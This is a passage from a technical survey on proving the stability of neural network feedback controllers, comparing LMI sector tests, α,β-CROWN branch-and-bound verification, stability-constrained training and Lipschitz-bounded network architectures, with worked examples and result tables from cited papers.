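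The unstable example x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)) shows the procedure. For positive x, V = x² falls when

tanh(x) − 0.2x > 0.

This example bounds each term by a constant, which is cruder than using lines. For x between 1 and 4, tanh(x) is at least 0.76 and 0.2x is at most 0.8, so the lower bound on tanh(x) − 0.2x is −0.04, which is too low to prove that the difference is positive. Splitting the interval at 2.5 raises the lower bound to 0.26 on the left half and 0.19 on the right, so the difference is positive on both.

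The sector test covers the whole region with one pair of lines, both of which must pass through the equilibrium. Branch-and-bound splits the region so that the lines can follow the curve as closely as necessary, and the only remaining losses come from the choice of V and limited computing time. However, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero at the equilibrium, so no amount of splitting can prove it positive there. Users of α,β-CROWN therefore leave out a small set around the equilibrium.

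In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used α,β-CROWN to verify controllers that they had trained jointly with a Lyapunov function V. They choose a box and certify the part of it where V is below a level ρ. From every state in that part, V must decrease and the next state must stay in the box. The set V < ρ may extend beyond the box, which the sector test does not allow. This can recover much of the region that an ellipsoid loses. For six independent copies of the tanh loop, the largest ball covered only 8% of the region of attraction. Yang and colleagues' conditions can certify nearly all of it with the same quadratic V, because each step keeps the state inside the cube.

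In two of their examples the controller cannot measure the full state, so a second network estimates it. The estimation errors then count as additional states:

| Loop | States, with estimation errors | Controller layers | Lyapunov function | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | network (16, 16, 8) | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | network (16, 16, 8) | 39 s |
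| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8, 8 | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8, 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier on controllers from an earlier project that had used mixed-integer programming. Their verifier took 129 seconds for a cart-pole, compared with 448 for the earlier method, and 217 seconds for a planar aircraft with six state variables, compared with 1,935. While preparing the comparison, they found an error in the earlier project's code for the aircraft. The code left out states with any coordinate below 0.1 in magnitude, which is 47% of the box, when it should have left out only states with every coordinate below 0.1, about a millionth of the box. The corrected code failed to train a controller for the aircraft.

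*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN to continuous time, where it must bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's velocity. α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds on loops with two states, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear inequalities, took between two minutes and eleven hours. A cart-pole with four states took α,β-CROWN 21 hours. For a planar quadrotor with six states, 58 hours of computation proved only that the state never leaves a certain set. For a quadrotor with twelve states, Li and colleagues had to rely on simulation, in which more than a million trajectories converged.

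These times rise steeply because the verifier splits the state space. Cutting every side of a box into 32 pieces gives about a thousand boxes for two states, a million for four and a billion for six. The software splits only where necessary, but the number of boxes still rises steeply with the number of states.

Li and colleagues also have a more careful way to exclude the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They leave out the set where V is below a small level c₁ and prove that trajectories enter this set and never leave it. In their examples, the set makes up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

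### Both methods on one pendulum

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) applies an LMI test and α,β-CROWN to the same feedback loop. The plant is an inverted pendulum whose motor can exert only 2% more torque than gravity does when the pendulum is horizontal. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. An LMI method supplied the controller's initial weights and a quadratic V.

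In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the torque limit acts on the pendulum. The certificate is a dissipation inequality, which generalises the Lyapunov condition to loops with disturbances:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ γ²|d(k)|² − |e(k)|².

Here d is the disturbance, and e contains the angle and angular velocity. Summing the inequality over time bounds the gain from d to e by γ, which was 100. A second condition keeps the state in the certified set. The other experiment has no disturbance, but an unknown error of up to 25% changes the motor's torque. The right-hand side is then zero, so the inequality becomes a stability condition.

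Junnarkar and colleagues first verified the initial controller and V with both methods. They then improved V, or V and the controller together, by adversarial training. In each round, the training program draws random combinations of state, disturbance and model error, and uses gradient steps to move them towards violations of the conditions. It stores the worst violations and adjusts the weights to remove them. The training objective also rewards a V whose certified set includes states just outside the initial one. After several rounds in which the search finds no violations, the program simulates the loop from a wider box and enlarges the training region to include the trajectories that converge. The trained V is the quadratic function multiplied by a network's output, which stays between 0.5 and 1.5 in the first experiment. The search cannot prove that no violations exist, so α,β-CROWN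 verifies the result at the end.

The areas are in rad · rad/s, and the times include training:

| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with torque error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

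The first two rows use the same V, so the 51-fold difference in the disturbance experiment comes entirely from the quadratic constraints on the sine, the saturation and the neurons. Training V adds another 32%, some of which may come from a better quadratic part rather than the network. Training the controller as well adds 16%.

The gradient search also shows that α,β-CROWN misses little. With the initial V, the search found violations in every set it tried with an area above 8.2, so no verifier could certify noticeably more with that V. The LMI therefore certified about 2% of the area that could be certified. After joint training, the search found a limit of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN certified 12.5.

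### How far the comparison carries

The result comes from one small loop that is hard for sector bounds. The motor is so weak that it saturates over much of the region of interest, and the pendulum swings far enough that the sine term is no longer close to linear. The gap would probably be smaller for a nearly linear plant whose commands stay within their limits, and the sector test missed nothing in the one-neuron examples.

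The LMI could also have done better on this pendulum. Junnarkar and colleagues searched over multipliers and sector ranges but kept the initial P, which came from a design step that ignored the torque limit. In the theorem of Yin and colleagues, P is also a decision variable. The constraints were also static. Dynamic multipliers enlarged the certified region in the vehicle-steering experiment, but only by a factor of about 1.85.

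All the areas are projections of four-dimensional regions onto the two pendulum states. A pendulum state counts as certified if the proof covers it for at least one internal state of the controller, so the guarantee may hold only when the controller starts at particular values.

The α,β-CROWN proof also leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin, where the inequality may fail, so the gain bound is not strictly proven for trajectories that pass through the ball. An LMI can often fill such a gap, because near the equilibrium the sine is almost linear and the motor does not saturate, so narrow sectors suffice. In the tanh example, a local sector immediately proves that V decreases on the small interval that branch-and-bound can never finish checking.

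The computing time of α,β-CROWN depends most on the number of states, and its largest complete proofs here cover eight states. Korda used LMI tests to certify plants with 50 states. These tests slow down as neurons are added, but a laptop could still handle the docking controller with 514 neurons. An LMI can also prove global stability, which α,β-CROWN cannot do because it needs a bounded box. The LMI certificate is a single matrix with a list of multipliers that anyone can check, while a branch-and-bound proof depends on every box that the software examined and, as the aircraft example showed, every box that it skipped.

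Both methods need quadratic constraints when part of the plant is unknown. Junnarkar and colleagues write the torque error as w = 0.25 w̃ u, where u is the motor torque, and let α,β-CROWN split the range of w̃ from −1 to 1 as if it were another state. This covers only errors that stay within 25% of the torque at every step. An IQC that bounds only the error's total energy can cover errors with memory, such as those from a flexible shaft that keeps vibrating after the torque drops to zero. Junnarkar and colleagues leave the extension to IQCs for future work. It would give the verifier one more dimension to split for every number the IQC's filter stores.

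## Training a controller to pass the test

All these tests apply to a finished controller. When a test fails, the designer must change the network and try again, usually without knowing which weights caused the failure. Several groups have therefore built the stability condition into training, so that the learning algorithm either favours networks that pass or is restricted to them. The main obstacle is that the sector test's matrix inequality is an LMI only when the network's weights are fixed.

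### Where convexity is lost

Consider the stable plant of the earlier examples with one neuron, an input weight c and an output weight g:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − g tanh(cx(k)).

With V = Px² and multiplier λ, the test requires

[ −0.75P,  λc − gP/2 ;  λc − gP/2,  g²P − 2λ ] ≺ 0.

If g and c are known numbers, P and λ enter the matrix linearly. If the training algorithm can also change g and c, the matrix contains the products gP, g²P and λc, and the problem is no longer convex. In larger networks, the output weights multiply P, and all the other weights multiply the neurons' multipliers Λ.

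Rearranging the inequality cannot fix this, because the set of stabilizing weights is not convex. This loop is globally stable when gc lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The pairs (g, c) = (3, 0.4) and (0.4, 3) both give a stable loop with gc = 1.2, but their average, (1.7, 1.7), gives an unstable loop with gc = 2.89.

### A change of variables

For a linear controller u = Kx, control theorists have long had a way round the same difficulty. The stability condition (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) ≺ P contains products of K and P. Let Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ. The condition is then equivalent to

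[ Q,  (AQ + BL)ᵀ ;  AQ + BL,  Q ] ≻ 0,

which is linear in Q and L. The designer solves for both and recovers K = LQ⁻¹.

Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, extend this substitution to neural networks. They begin with a loop transformation, which shifts and rescales each activation function and adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. For a neuron with sector [α, β], they write

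w = ½(α + β)v + ½(β − α)z.

The new signal z satisfies |z| ≤ |v|, so the neuron's constraint is λ(v² − z²) ≥ 0, with no term that multiplies input by output. The stability condition becomes

MᵀSM ≺ S,

where S has P and Λ on its diagonal, and M takes (x, z) to the next state and v. M is linear in the transformed weights Ñ. The inequality has the same form as the one for a linear controller, so setting Q = S⁻¹ and L = ÑQ turns it into an LMI.

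The difficulty reappears in the link between Ñ and the real weights. In the one-neuron example, the transformed controller is

u = −(gc/2)x − (g/2)z,  v = cx.

The coefficient of x in the command must equal the product of the other two coefficients. The LMI does not enforce this requirement, so its solution may not correspond to any network of the intended form. Adding a separate linear term kx to the controller frees the coefficient and removes the requirement. A deeper feedforward network must satisfy further equations, which are not convex. Local sectors complicate the problem further because α and β depend on the weights through interval propagation.

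### Keeping the Lipschitz constant small

Designers can avoid the LMI during training by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant instead. The cheapest method is spectral normalization, the rescaling of weight matrices that Takase and colleagues used to satisfy the small-gain condition. A plant with one state shows why their aircraft controller could perform so poorly:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k).

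The plant has a gain of 10, so the small-gain test limits the controller's slope to 0.1. The fastest loop it can certify multiplies the state by just over 0.8 at each step, compared with 0.9 without control. The sector test certifies u = −g tanh(x) for every g up to 1.9, including g = 0.9, which removes small errors almost completely in one step.

Takase and colleagues therefore propose a second method that normalizes only the hidden layers and leaves the output layer unconstrained. The designer runs the local sector test after training. They trained tanh networks with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. On the aircraft, the hidden layers had norms of 1 and the output layer's norm reached 24. The product of these norms is about 740 times the small-gain limit, yet the controller passed the local test. It earned almost the same reward as an ordinary PPO network and had a larger certified region.

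An experiment compared three settings on a linearised inverted pendulum, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Lower norms in the hidden layers gave larger certified regions but slower learning. After 200,000 training steps, the trajectories were almost the same for all three settings. The product of the layers' norms was between 1.7 and 2.5, compared with 16.8 for the ordinary network.

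The method works because small hidden weights keep the neurons' inputs in the range where tanh is nearly linear and its local sector is narrow. For example, with the unstable plant 1.2x + u, the controller u = −s tanh(x/s) has slope −1 at zero for every s, but the region of attraction extends to just under 5s in each direction. Raising s from 1 to 10 enlarges the region tenfold, but it also raises the largest possible command from 1 to 10, which a real motor may not be able to deliver. A larger s also makes the controller more nearly linear, and a network normalized too strongly similarly loses the nonlinearity that was the reason for using it.

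In their 2020 paper on robust networks, Pauli and colleagues constrain a tighter Lipschitz bound during training. Yin and colleagues note that this approach keeps the constraint convex by setting the lower limit of every sector to zero, which they consider too coarse for closed-loop stability. If the plant is unstable and the controller has no linear term, a lower limit of zero makes a stability proof impossible.

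A Lipschitz limit can also reduce sensitivity to measurement errors. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) describes how to learn a controller from recorded states and commands, without a plant model. The controller stores commands at sampled states, rather than using a neural network, and limits how much the commands at neighbouring states may differ. This makes the training problem convex.

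For a vehicle with four states, the expert was a linear controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A learner whose constant was limited to 1 reproduced the expert exactly. A learner limited to 0.1 tracked less well. Measurement errors of up to 0.5 barely affected its tracking, but they visibly degraded the other two controllers' tracking. The results were similar for a wheeled robot whose expert had a constant of 16.65, with limits of 50 and 0.5.

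Al Makdah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and robustness. They measure robustness by how much measurement errors increase the control cost, so a controller that ignores its measurements gets a perfect score. A low Lipschitz constant also doesn't imply stability. For the plant 1.2x + u, every controller with π(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.2 lets the state grow. The paper's stability theorem relies on the learned controller staying close to an expert that already stabilizes the plant. When measurement or learning errors persist, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a neighbourhood of the target.

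### Imitating an expert under the LMI

Yin and colleagues put the full stability condition into imitation learning. They minimise

η₁ · (imitation loss) − η₂ log det Q₁,

where Q₁ = P⁻¹. The second term rewards a large certified ellipsoid, and the weights η₁ and η₂ set the balance. The constraints are the LMI in Q and L, an LMI that keeps the ellipsoid inside the permitted states, and the equation that ties L and Q to the real network.

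They solve the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps. The first adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent, the second solves an SDP for Q and L, and the third increases the penalty on any mismatch between the two sets of variables. Because the overall problem is not convex, ADMM is not guaranteed to find the best solution, or any solution.

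They tested the method on three linear plants with tanh networks of two hidden layers:

| Plant | Expert | Neurons | ADMM iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | MPC | 10 + 10 | 16 |
| Aircraft pitch | linear controller | 16 + 16 | 20 |
| Vehicle steering | MPC | 10 + 10 | 20 |

On the aircraft, the certified ellipsoids were larger than the expert's. The comparison concerns how much of the permitted set each ellipsoid fills, since without limits a linear plant with a stabilizing linear controller converges from every state. On the vehicle, raising η₂ from 100 to 500 increased the determinant of Q₁ from 543 to 663, and the ellipsoid's volume by about 10%. In both cases, the larger region came with less accurate imitation. Yin and colleagues compare each network with its expert rather than with an unconstrained network, so the results do not show how much imitation error the LMI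 causes. Running the network for 500 vehicle steps took about 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for the MPC law.

When ADMM stopped, the real network's transformed weights still differed from the certified ones by a norm of 0.17 for the pendulum, and by 0.14 and 0.08 for the two vehicle controllers. The LMI proves stability for the certified weights, and that proof covers the real network only if the difference is small enough. The ordinary test should therefore be run once more on the finished network.

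Training also needs much larger SDPs than verification. For the vehicle network with 20 neurons, the verification SDP has 30 unknowns and the training SDP has 534. With two layers of 32 neurons, the training SDP would have about 4,500. Yin and colleagues say that the solver's time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so each training iteration would take roughly 600 times as long as it does with 20 neurons. The method also sets all biases to zero to keep the equilibrium at the origin, which Yin and colleagues call "arguably an underuse" of neural networks.

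### Projection after each gradient step

Reinforcement learning has no expert to imitate, and the controller often cannot measure the whole state. A pendulum's sensor may measure the angle but not the velocity, so the controller needs memory to estimate the velocity. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) train recurrent networks for such plants. Each training round takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, then replaces the new weights with the nearest ones in a convex set of certified controllers.

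Their controllers include direct linear terms, so the transformed weights correspond one-to-one to the real ones and need no extra equation. Gu and colleagues also want the weights themselves as unknowns, since the projection has to measure how far they move. This leaves both P and Q₁ = P⁻¹ in the condition. They remove P with the inequality

P ⪰ 2P̄ − P̄Q₁P̄,

where P̄ is the value of P from the previous round. With one state, this replaces the curve 1/q by its tangent at q = 1/P̄, which never lies above the curve. They treat Λ in the same way. The new condition is an LMI, and every controller that satisfies it also satisfies the original condition.

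The tangent makes the new condition stricter than the original in general, but the next projection always has a solution. At Q₁ = P̄⁻¹ the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the new set contains every controller that the previous P and Λ certify, including the previous controller.

The Colorado State group used a related scheme around 2000, keeping each weight in a certified range around its current value. Gu and colleagues' convex set allows larger updates. With both methods, every controller produced during training has a stability proof, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

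The experiments compared the projected method with plain policy gradient on six simulated tasks, using three random seeds for each: an inverted pendulum in linear and nonlinear versions, a cart-pole, a two-link arm with one motor, a vehicle, and frequency regulation in a 39-bus power grid. The projected method reached a high reward within the first few projections on every task, and it converged after a single step on the cart-pole, vehicle and power grid. Plain policy gradient settled at lower rewards on the cart-pole, two-link arm and power grid, and needed more steps on the others. With its final controllers, the simulated system diverged for some starting states on every task except the vehicle, which is stable without control.

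Convergence in one step suggests that much of the advantage came from the plant model. The projection uses the model's matrices, and Gu and colleagues take the initial P from a standard method for designing linear controllers. Plain policy gradient uses none of this information. The comparison shows that projection with a model outperforms learning without one, but not how much of the improvement is due to the stability constraint and how much to the model.

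Each projection solves an SDP whose number of unknowns grows with the square of the combined number of neurons and controller states. The projections happen only during training, so the finished controller runs like any other recurrent network.

### Guarantees about disturbances

Stability alone does not limit how strongly a disturbance affects the plant. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) extend projection to dissipation inequalities, which can bound the gain from disturbances to errors. The plant may contain an uncertain block with a known IQC. The controller is a recurrent implicit network, in which neurons can feed one another within a single time step.

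They adapt a change of variables that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali published for linear controllers in 1997. For a fixed multiplier on the plant's uncertain block, the resulting LMI is equivalent to the original condition with positive definite P and Λ, so they no longer need the tangent and avoid its loss. To keep the algebra simple, they give the controller as many internal states as the plant.

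After each PPO step, the algorithm tests the new weights. If they pass, training continues without a projection. If not, one SDP finds a nearby certified controller in the new variables and supplies P and Λ. A second SDP holds these fixed and finds the certified weights closest to those PPO proposed.

Junnarkar and colleagues compared four controllers: the certified network with 16 neurons, the same kind of network without the constraint, an ordinary feedforward network with a similar number of weights, and a certified linear controller. The first task was to control a pendulum from its measured angle, with a reward for using little torque. Over five training runs of about six million steps, the certified network earned a final reward comparable to that of the unconstrained networks, while the linear controller levelled off at a lower reward. The proof covers the sine term for angles up to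 180 degrees but omits the simulation's torque limit of 2 Nm, so it applies only while the commanded torque stays within that limit.

The second task was a cart carrying a flexible rod. The certificate used a simpler model with a rigid rod and an uncertain block large enough to cover the bending. It limited the gain from a disturbance in the command to the rigid model's state to 0.99. Over three runs of ten million steps, the feedforward network earned the most reward, followed by the unconstrained implicit network and then the certified one, which earned only slightly less. The linear controller with the same guarantee earned much less than all three. To train reliably, the certified network needed a learning rate one fifth of the others'.

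### Stability margins

Aviation engineers usually state robustness requirements as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate. The earlier loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2tanh(x(k)) has a phase margin of about 55 degrees near zero. A one-step delay destabilised it because the delay adds 101 degrees of lag at the frequency where this margin is measured.

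Some loops have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable when both change slightly at once. The disk margin covers simultaneous changes. It multiplies the command by any complex factor of the form

(1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α.

The number α sets the size of the disk, and σ skews it towards higher or lower gains. With σ = 0 and α = 0.5, the loop tolerates gain factors from 0.6 to 1.67, phase shifts of up to 28 degrees, or combinations of smaller gain and phase changes.

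*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) turns this requirement into a training constraint. It replaces δ with an uncertain system that may be nonlinear or time-varying and has a gain below α. A quadratic constraint describes this system, so the same projection applies. Training can then improve a reward while keeping the margins required of a conventional controller. The paper's static constraint covers more kinds of uncertainty than the classical margin, so it may reject a controller that meets the classical requirement. Adding filters can restrict the constraint to linear time-invariant errors.

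### Certifying only at the end

Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave the certificate out of the first round of training. Their train-certify-retrain loop trains an implicit network by simulation and keeps its internal equations solvable by limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the neurons' interconnection matrix. It then fixes the network and solves the LMI. If the LMI has no solution, training resumes with a penalty

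γ max(0, ν),

where ν is the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix for the current P and Λ. The designer accepts the network only after it passes. The counterexample-guided training described earlier follows a similar pattern, with a branch-and-bound verifier in place of the LMI.

The proof depends only on the finished weights, so any training algorithm can supply the candidates. But the loop is not guaranteed to end with a certified network. When the aim is only stability, the penalty also requires the designer to fix the scale of P and Λ, because dividing both by two also halves ν without changing the controller.

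None of the three numerical examples runs the loop. One uses the leaky-ReLU controller described earlier, with hand-chosen weights, on the plant 1.2x + u. Its cost from a starting state x₀ is 1.0744x₀², and the LMI gives an upper bound of 1.3006x₀², about 21% higher. Removing the connections between neurons raises the cost only to 1.0789x₀². Another example illustrates a theorem about a one-state plant. The last applies a linear controller to an unstable two-state plant and clips its command at the actuator limits. The clipped controller's average cost, estimated from 200,000 random starts, is 1.358, compared with 3.347 for the best linear controller found among those that never exceed the limits.

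### An advantage over linear control

The theorem compares a small neural controller with every linear controller of finite order, meaning one with finitely many internal states. The plant is

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), with |u(k)| ≤ 1,

and the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of βᵏx(k)², with a discount factor β of at most 1. The linear controllers must respect the command limit for every starting state.

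A linear controller's memory cannot yet depend on x(0) at the first step, so its first command has the form d + κx(0). This command stays within the limit for all starting states only if |d| + |κ| ≤ 1. The best such command is −x(0), which gives x(1) = 0.5x(0), with a mean square of 1/12. Later costs cannot be negative, so the total cost is at least 1/3 + β/12.

The neural controller has two ReLU neurons and computes −1.5x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. It brings any state of magnitude 2/3 or less to zero in one step. For larger initial states, the first command is at its limit and the second brings the state to zero. The mean square of x(1) is 1/36, and every later state is zero. The total is 1/3 + β/36, which is lower than that of every admissible linear controller by at least β/18. For β = 1, the total is 0.361, compared with at least 0.417 for the linear controllers.

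The result also holds if the cost includes ru(k)² with r below 8β/(32 + 9β), or about 0.195 for β = 1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui give a general test that compares a certified upper bound for a neural controller with a lower bound for linear ones, but they do not extend the strict advantage to all plants.

The choice of linear controllers for comparison limits this result more than the size of the plant does. The winning controller is the linear law u = −1.5x with its output clipped, which a physical actuator would do anyway. The theorem's linear class excludes that law because its command exceeds the limit before clipping. The theorem therefore proves that allowing saturation helps, and a conventional controller can saturate too. It is not evidence that training finds better controllers, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out that no neural controller can beat the best nonlinear feedback law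 in general. Their global stability LMI also cannot certify the winning controller, because the plant is unstable and the command is bounded. The proof works only because it follows trajectories from a limited set of starting states.

### When the constraint costs performance

A stability constraint lowers the achievable reward only if it excludes the controllers with the highest reward. The small-gain condition excluded nearly all useful controllers for the aircraft. The dissipativity condition excluded little of value for the pendulum, where the certified network matched the unconstrained ones. It excluded somewhat more for the flexible rod, where the condition was stricter because it included a gain limit and had to hold for every plant in the uncertainty set. The lower learning rate may also explain part of the difference.

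Constraints help most when untrained controllers usually fail. If almost every simulated run diverges, the rewards are all bad, and the learning algorithm has little information about what to change. Projection limits the search to controllers that at least bring the machine back to its target. Gu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Plain policy gradient produced no divergent runs on the vehicle, which is stable without control, but failed from some starting states on the other five tasks.

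The early advantage of the constrained networks may not last. In the experiments with dissipativity constraints, the unconstrained networks started poorly, without a certified controller, but after millions of training steps with PPO their rewards were at least as high as those of the constrained networks. Training an unconstrained network from the same certified linear controller would show how much of the early advantage comes from the starting point and how much from the projection.

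Average reward also understates the benefit of the constraint, because a few divergent runs may hardly change it. If a designer needs a proof at the end but not during training, spectral normalization followed by a test is the method that needs the least computation. It handled hidden layers of 64 neurons, while the controllers that Yin et al. and Junnarkar et al. trained with SDPs had 16 to 32 neurons in total. Projection is better when every intermediate controller must be safe to run, but the repeated SDPs make it hard to scale, which is a reason to look for architectures that don't need it.

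## Controllers that are stable by construction

Projection is needed because gradient descent can move a network's weights out of the certified set. The alternative is to train unconstrained parameters and compute the weights from them with a formula whose result is always in the set. For example, the system x(k+1) = ax(k) is stable when a lies strictly between −1 and 1, so setting a = tanh(θ) makes it stable for every real θ. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) calls such a formula a direct parameterization and gives one for neural networks with internal states. Ordinary gradient methods can then train the network without projections or penalties.

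### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has an internal state h and computes

h(k+1) = F h(k) + G w(k) + …,  v(k) = J h(k) + D w(k) + …,  w(k) = φ(v(k)),

where the dots stand for biases and terms linear in the network's input. Its output is another linear combination of h, w and the input. The matrix D lets neurons feed one another within a single time step, so w appears on both sides of the equations. If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the software can compute them in order. Deep feedforward networks are a special case, with the weights between layers stored in D. If D is full, the software has to solve for w iteratively, and there may be no solution or several. For example, w = ReLU(2w + 1) has no solution, while w = ReLU(2w − 1) has two, 0 and 1.

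Revay and colleagues require the network to be contracting, which means that any two runs with the same input converge to each other geometrically. Let δh, δv and δw be the differences between two such runs. The biases and inputs cancel, and with V = δhᵀPδh the condition is

V(k+1) − V(k) + 2 Σ λᵢδwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) < 0

for all δh and δw that are not both zero. This is the sector test applied to the network alone, with differences between runs in place of deviations from an equilibrium. To remove the products of unknowns that make this test non-convex during training, Revay and colleagues introduce an invertible matrix E and a positive definite matrix R, and treat the products F̄ = EF, Ḡ = EG, J̄ = ΛJ and D̄ = ΛD as the unknowns. The condition then follows from

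[ E + Eᵀ − R,  −J̄ᵀ,  F̄ᵀ ;  −J̄,  2Λ − D̄ − D̄ᵀ,  Ḡᵀ ;  F̄,  Ḡ,  R ] ≻ 0,

with P = EᵀR⁻¹E. The middle block also guarantees that the equation for w has exactly one solution, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

### From free parameters to weights

No solver is needed to satisfy this inequality, because every block of the matrix can be matched to a block of any positive definite matrix. Let X be a square matrix of free parameters and compute

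H = XᵀX + εI,

which is positive definite for every X if ε is a small positive number. Divide H into blocks that match the inequality. Then R = H₃₃, F̄ = H₃₁, Ḡ = H₃₂ and J̄ = −H₂₁. E is half of H₁₁ + H₃₃, plus any antisymmetric matrix, which is free to learn. For a network whose neurons can be computed in order, the diagonal of H₂₂ gives 2Λ and the entries below it give −D̄. Dividing out E and Λ recovers the actual weights. The input and output weights and the biases do not affect contraction, so training can change them directly.

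For a network with one state and one neuron, take the matrix X with rows (1, −1, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1). This X is invertible, so ε can be left out, and

H = [ 1, −1, 1 ;  −1, 2, −2 ;  1, −2, 3 ].

Then E = 2, Λ = 1, F = 0.5, G = −1 and J = 1. The formula gives h(k+1) = 0.5h(k) − φ(h(k)), the stable loop used in earlier examples, and its certificate P = 4/3. Any other X would also give a contracting network. Every REN that satisfies the original condition comes from some X, so training X instead of the weights excludes none of these networks.

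Adding terms to H gives the network a prescribed Lipschitz bound or another incremental IQC. Revay and colleagues tested how such a bound affects prediction accuracy by fitting RENs to vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter. Without a prescribed bound, the prediction error was 16.2%, and a search over inputs found a sensitivity of 91. With a bound of 10, the error rose to 30.0% and the search found a sensitivity of 8.8, so the certified bound was close to the true Lipschitz constant. Using a full matrix D did not noticeably improve the results.

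### Lipschitz-bounded layers

The same method does not carry over directly to a deep feedforward network with a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The LipSDP matrix has zero blocks between layers that are not neighbours, and the blocks for the neurons must be diagonal. An arbitrary XᵀX has neither property. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, solve this with a factorisation that preserves both. It leads to a new kind of layer, the sandwich layer, with input a and output

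√2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B a + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The matrices A and B come from free parameters through the Cayley transform. For single numbers, this transform reduces to a formula for points on the unit circle, A = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²) and B = −2y/(1 + y²), which satisfies A² + B² = 1 for every y.

To see that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, let δa be a change in its input and p the resulting change in the activations' outputs, multiplied by Ψ. The slope restriction gives ‖p‖² ≤ √2 pᵀBδa. The squared change in the layer's output is therefore

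2pᵀAAᵀp = 2‖p‖² − 2‖Bᵀp‖² ≤ ‖δa‖² − ‖√2Bᵀp − δa‖² ≤ ‖δa‖².

A chain of these layers also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its input and output each by √γ gives a bound of γ. Wang and Manchester prove that their parameterization covers exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP inequality. The parameterization includes the two-neuron cosine network with γ = 1, whereas a method that keeps the product of the norms at 1 would have to halve that network's output.

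### Lipschitz bounds in reinforcement learning

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested these layers on swinging up a pendulum. With a Lipschitz bound of 4, the average reward was −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network. The constrained network could still hold the pendulum upright when its measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, or when an adversary changed them by up to 0.11, but the unconstrained network could not. A bound of 3 was too strict and lowered performance, probably because the best swing-up controllers switch abruptly between positive and negative torque.

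They compared several architectures on the video game Pong, where the input is an image and the maximum reward is 21. The sensitivity below is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found. The last two columns give the smallest random noise and the smallest adversarial change to the image that made the policy lose on average:

| Policy | Certified bound | Sensitivity found | Reward | Noise to lose | Attack to lose |
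|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal layers | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

With a certified bound of 10, the policy with spectral normalization lost almost every point, while the one with sandwich layers nearly matched the unconstrained policy and withstood attacks more than ten times as large. Loose bounds explain only part of this difference, because with a bound of 100 the two policies had almost the same measured sensitivity, yet the one with spectral normalization still earned less reward and lost to smaller attacks. It also learned much more slowly, so longer training might narrow the gap. The attacks tried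 to change the policy's output at each step rather than to win the game, so an adversary that tried to win might succeed with smaller attacks.

None of these policies has a proof of closed-loop stability, because a Lipschitz bound alone does not provide one.

### Feeding the network prediction errors

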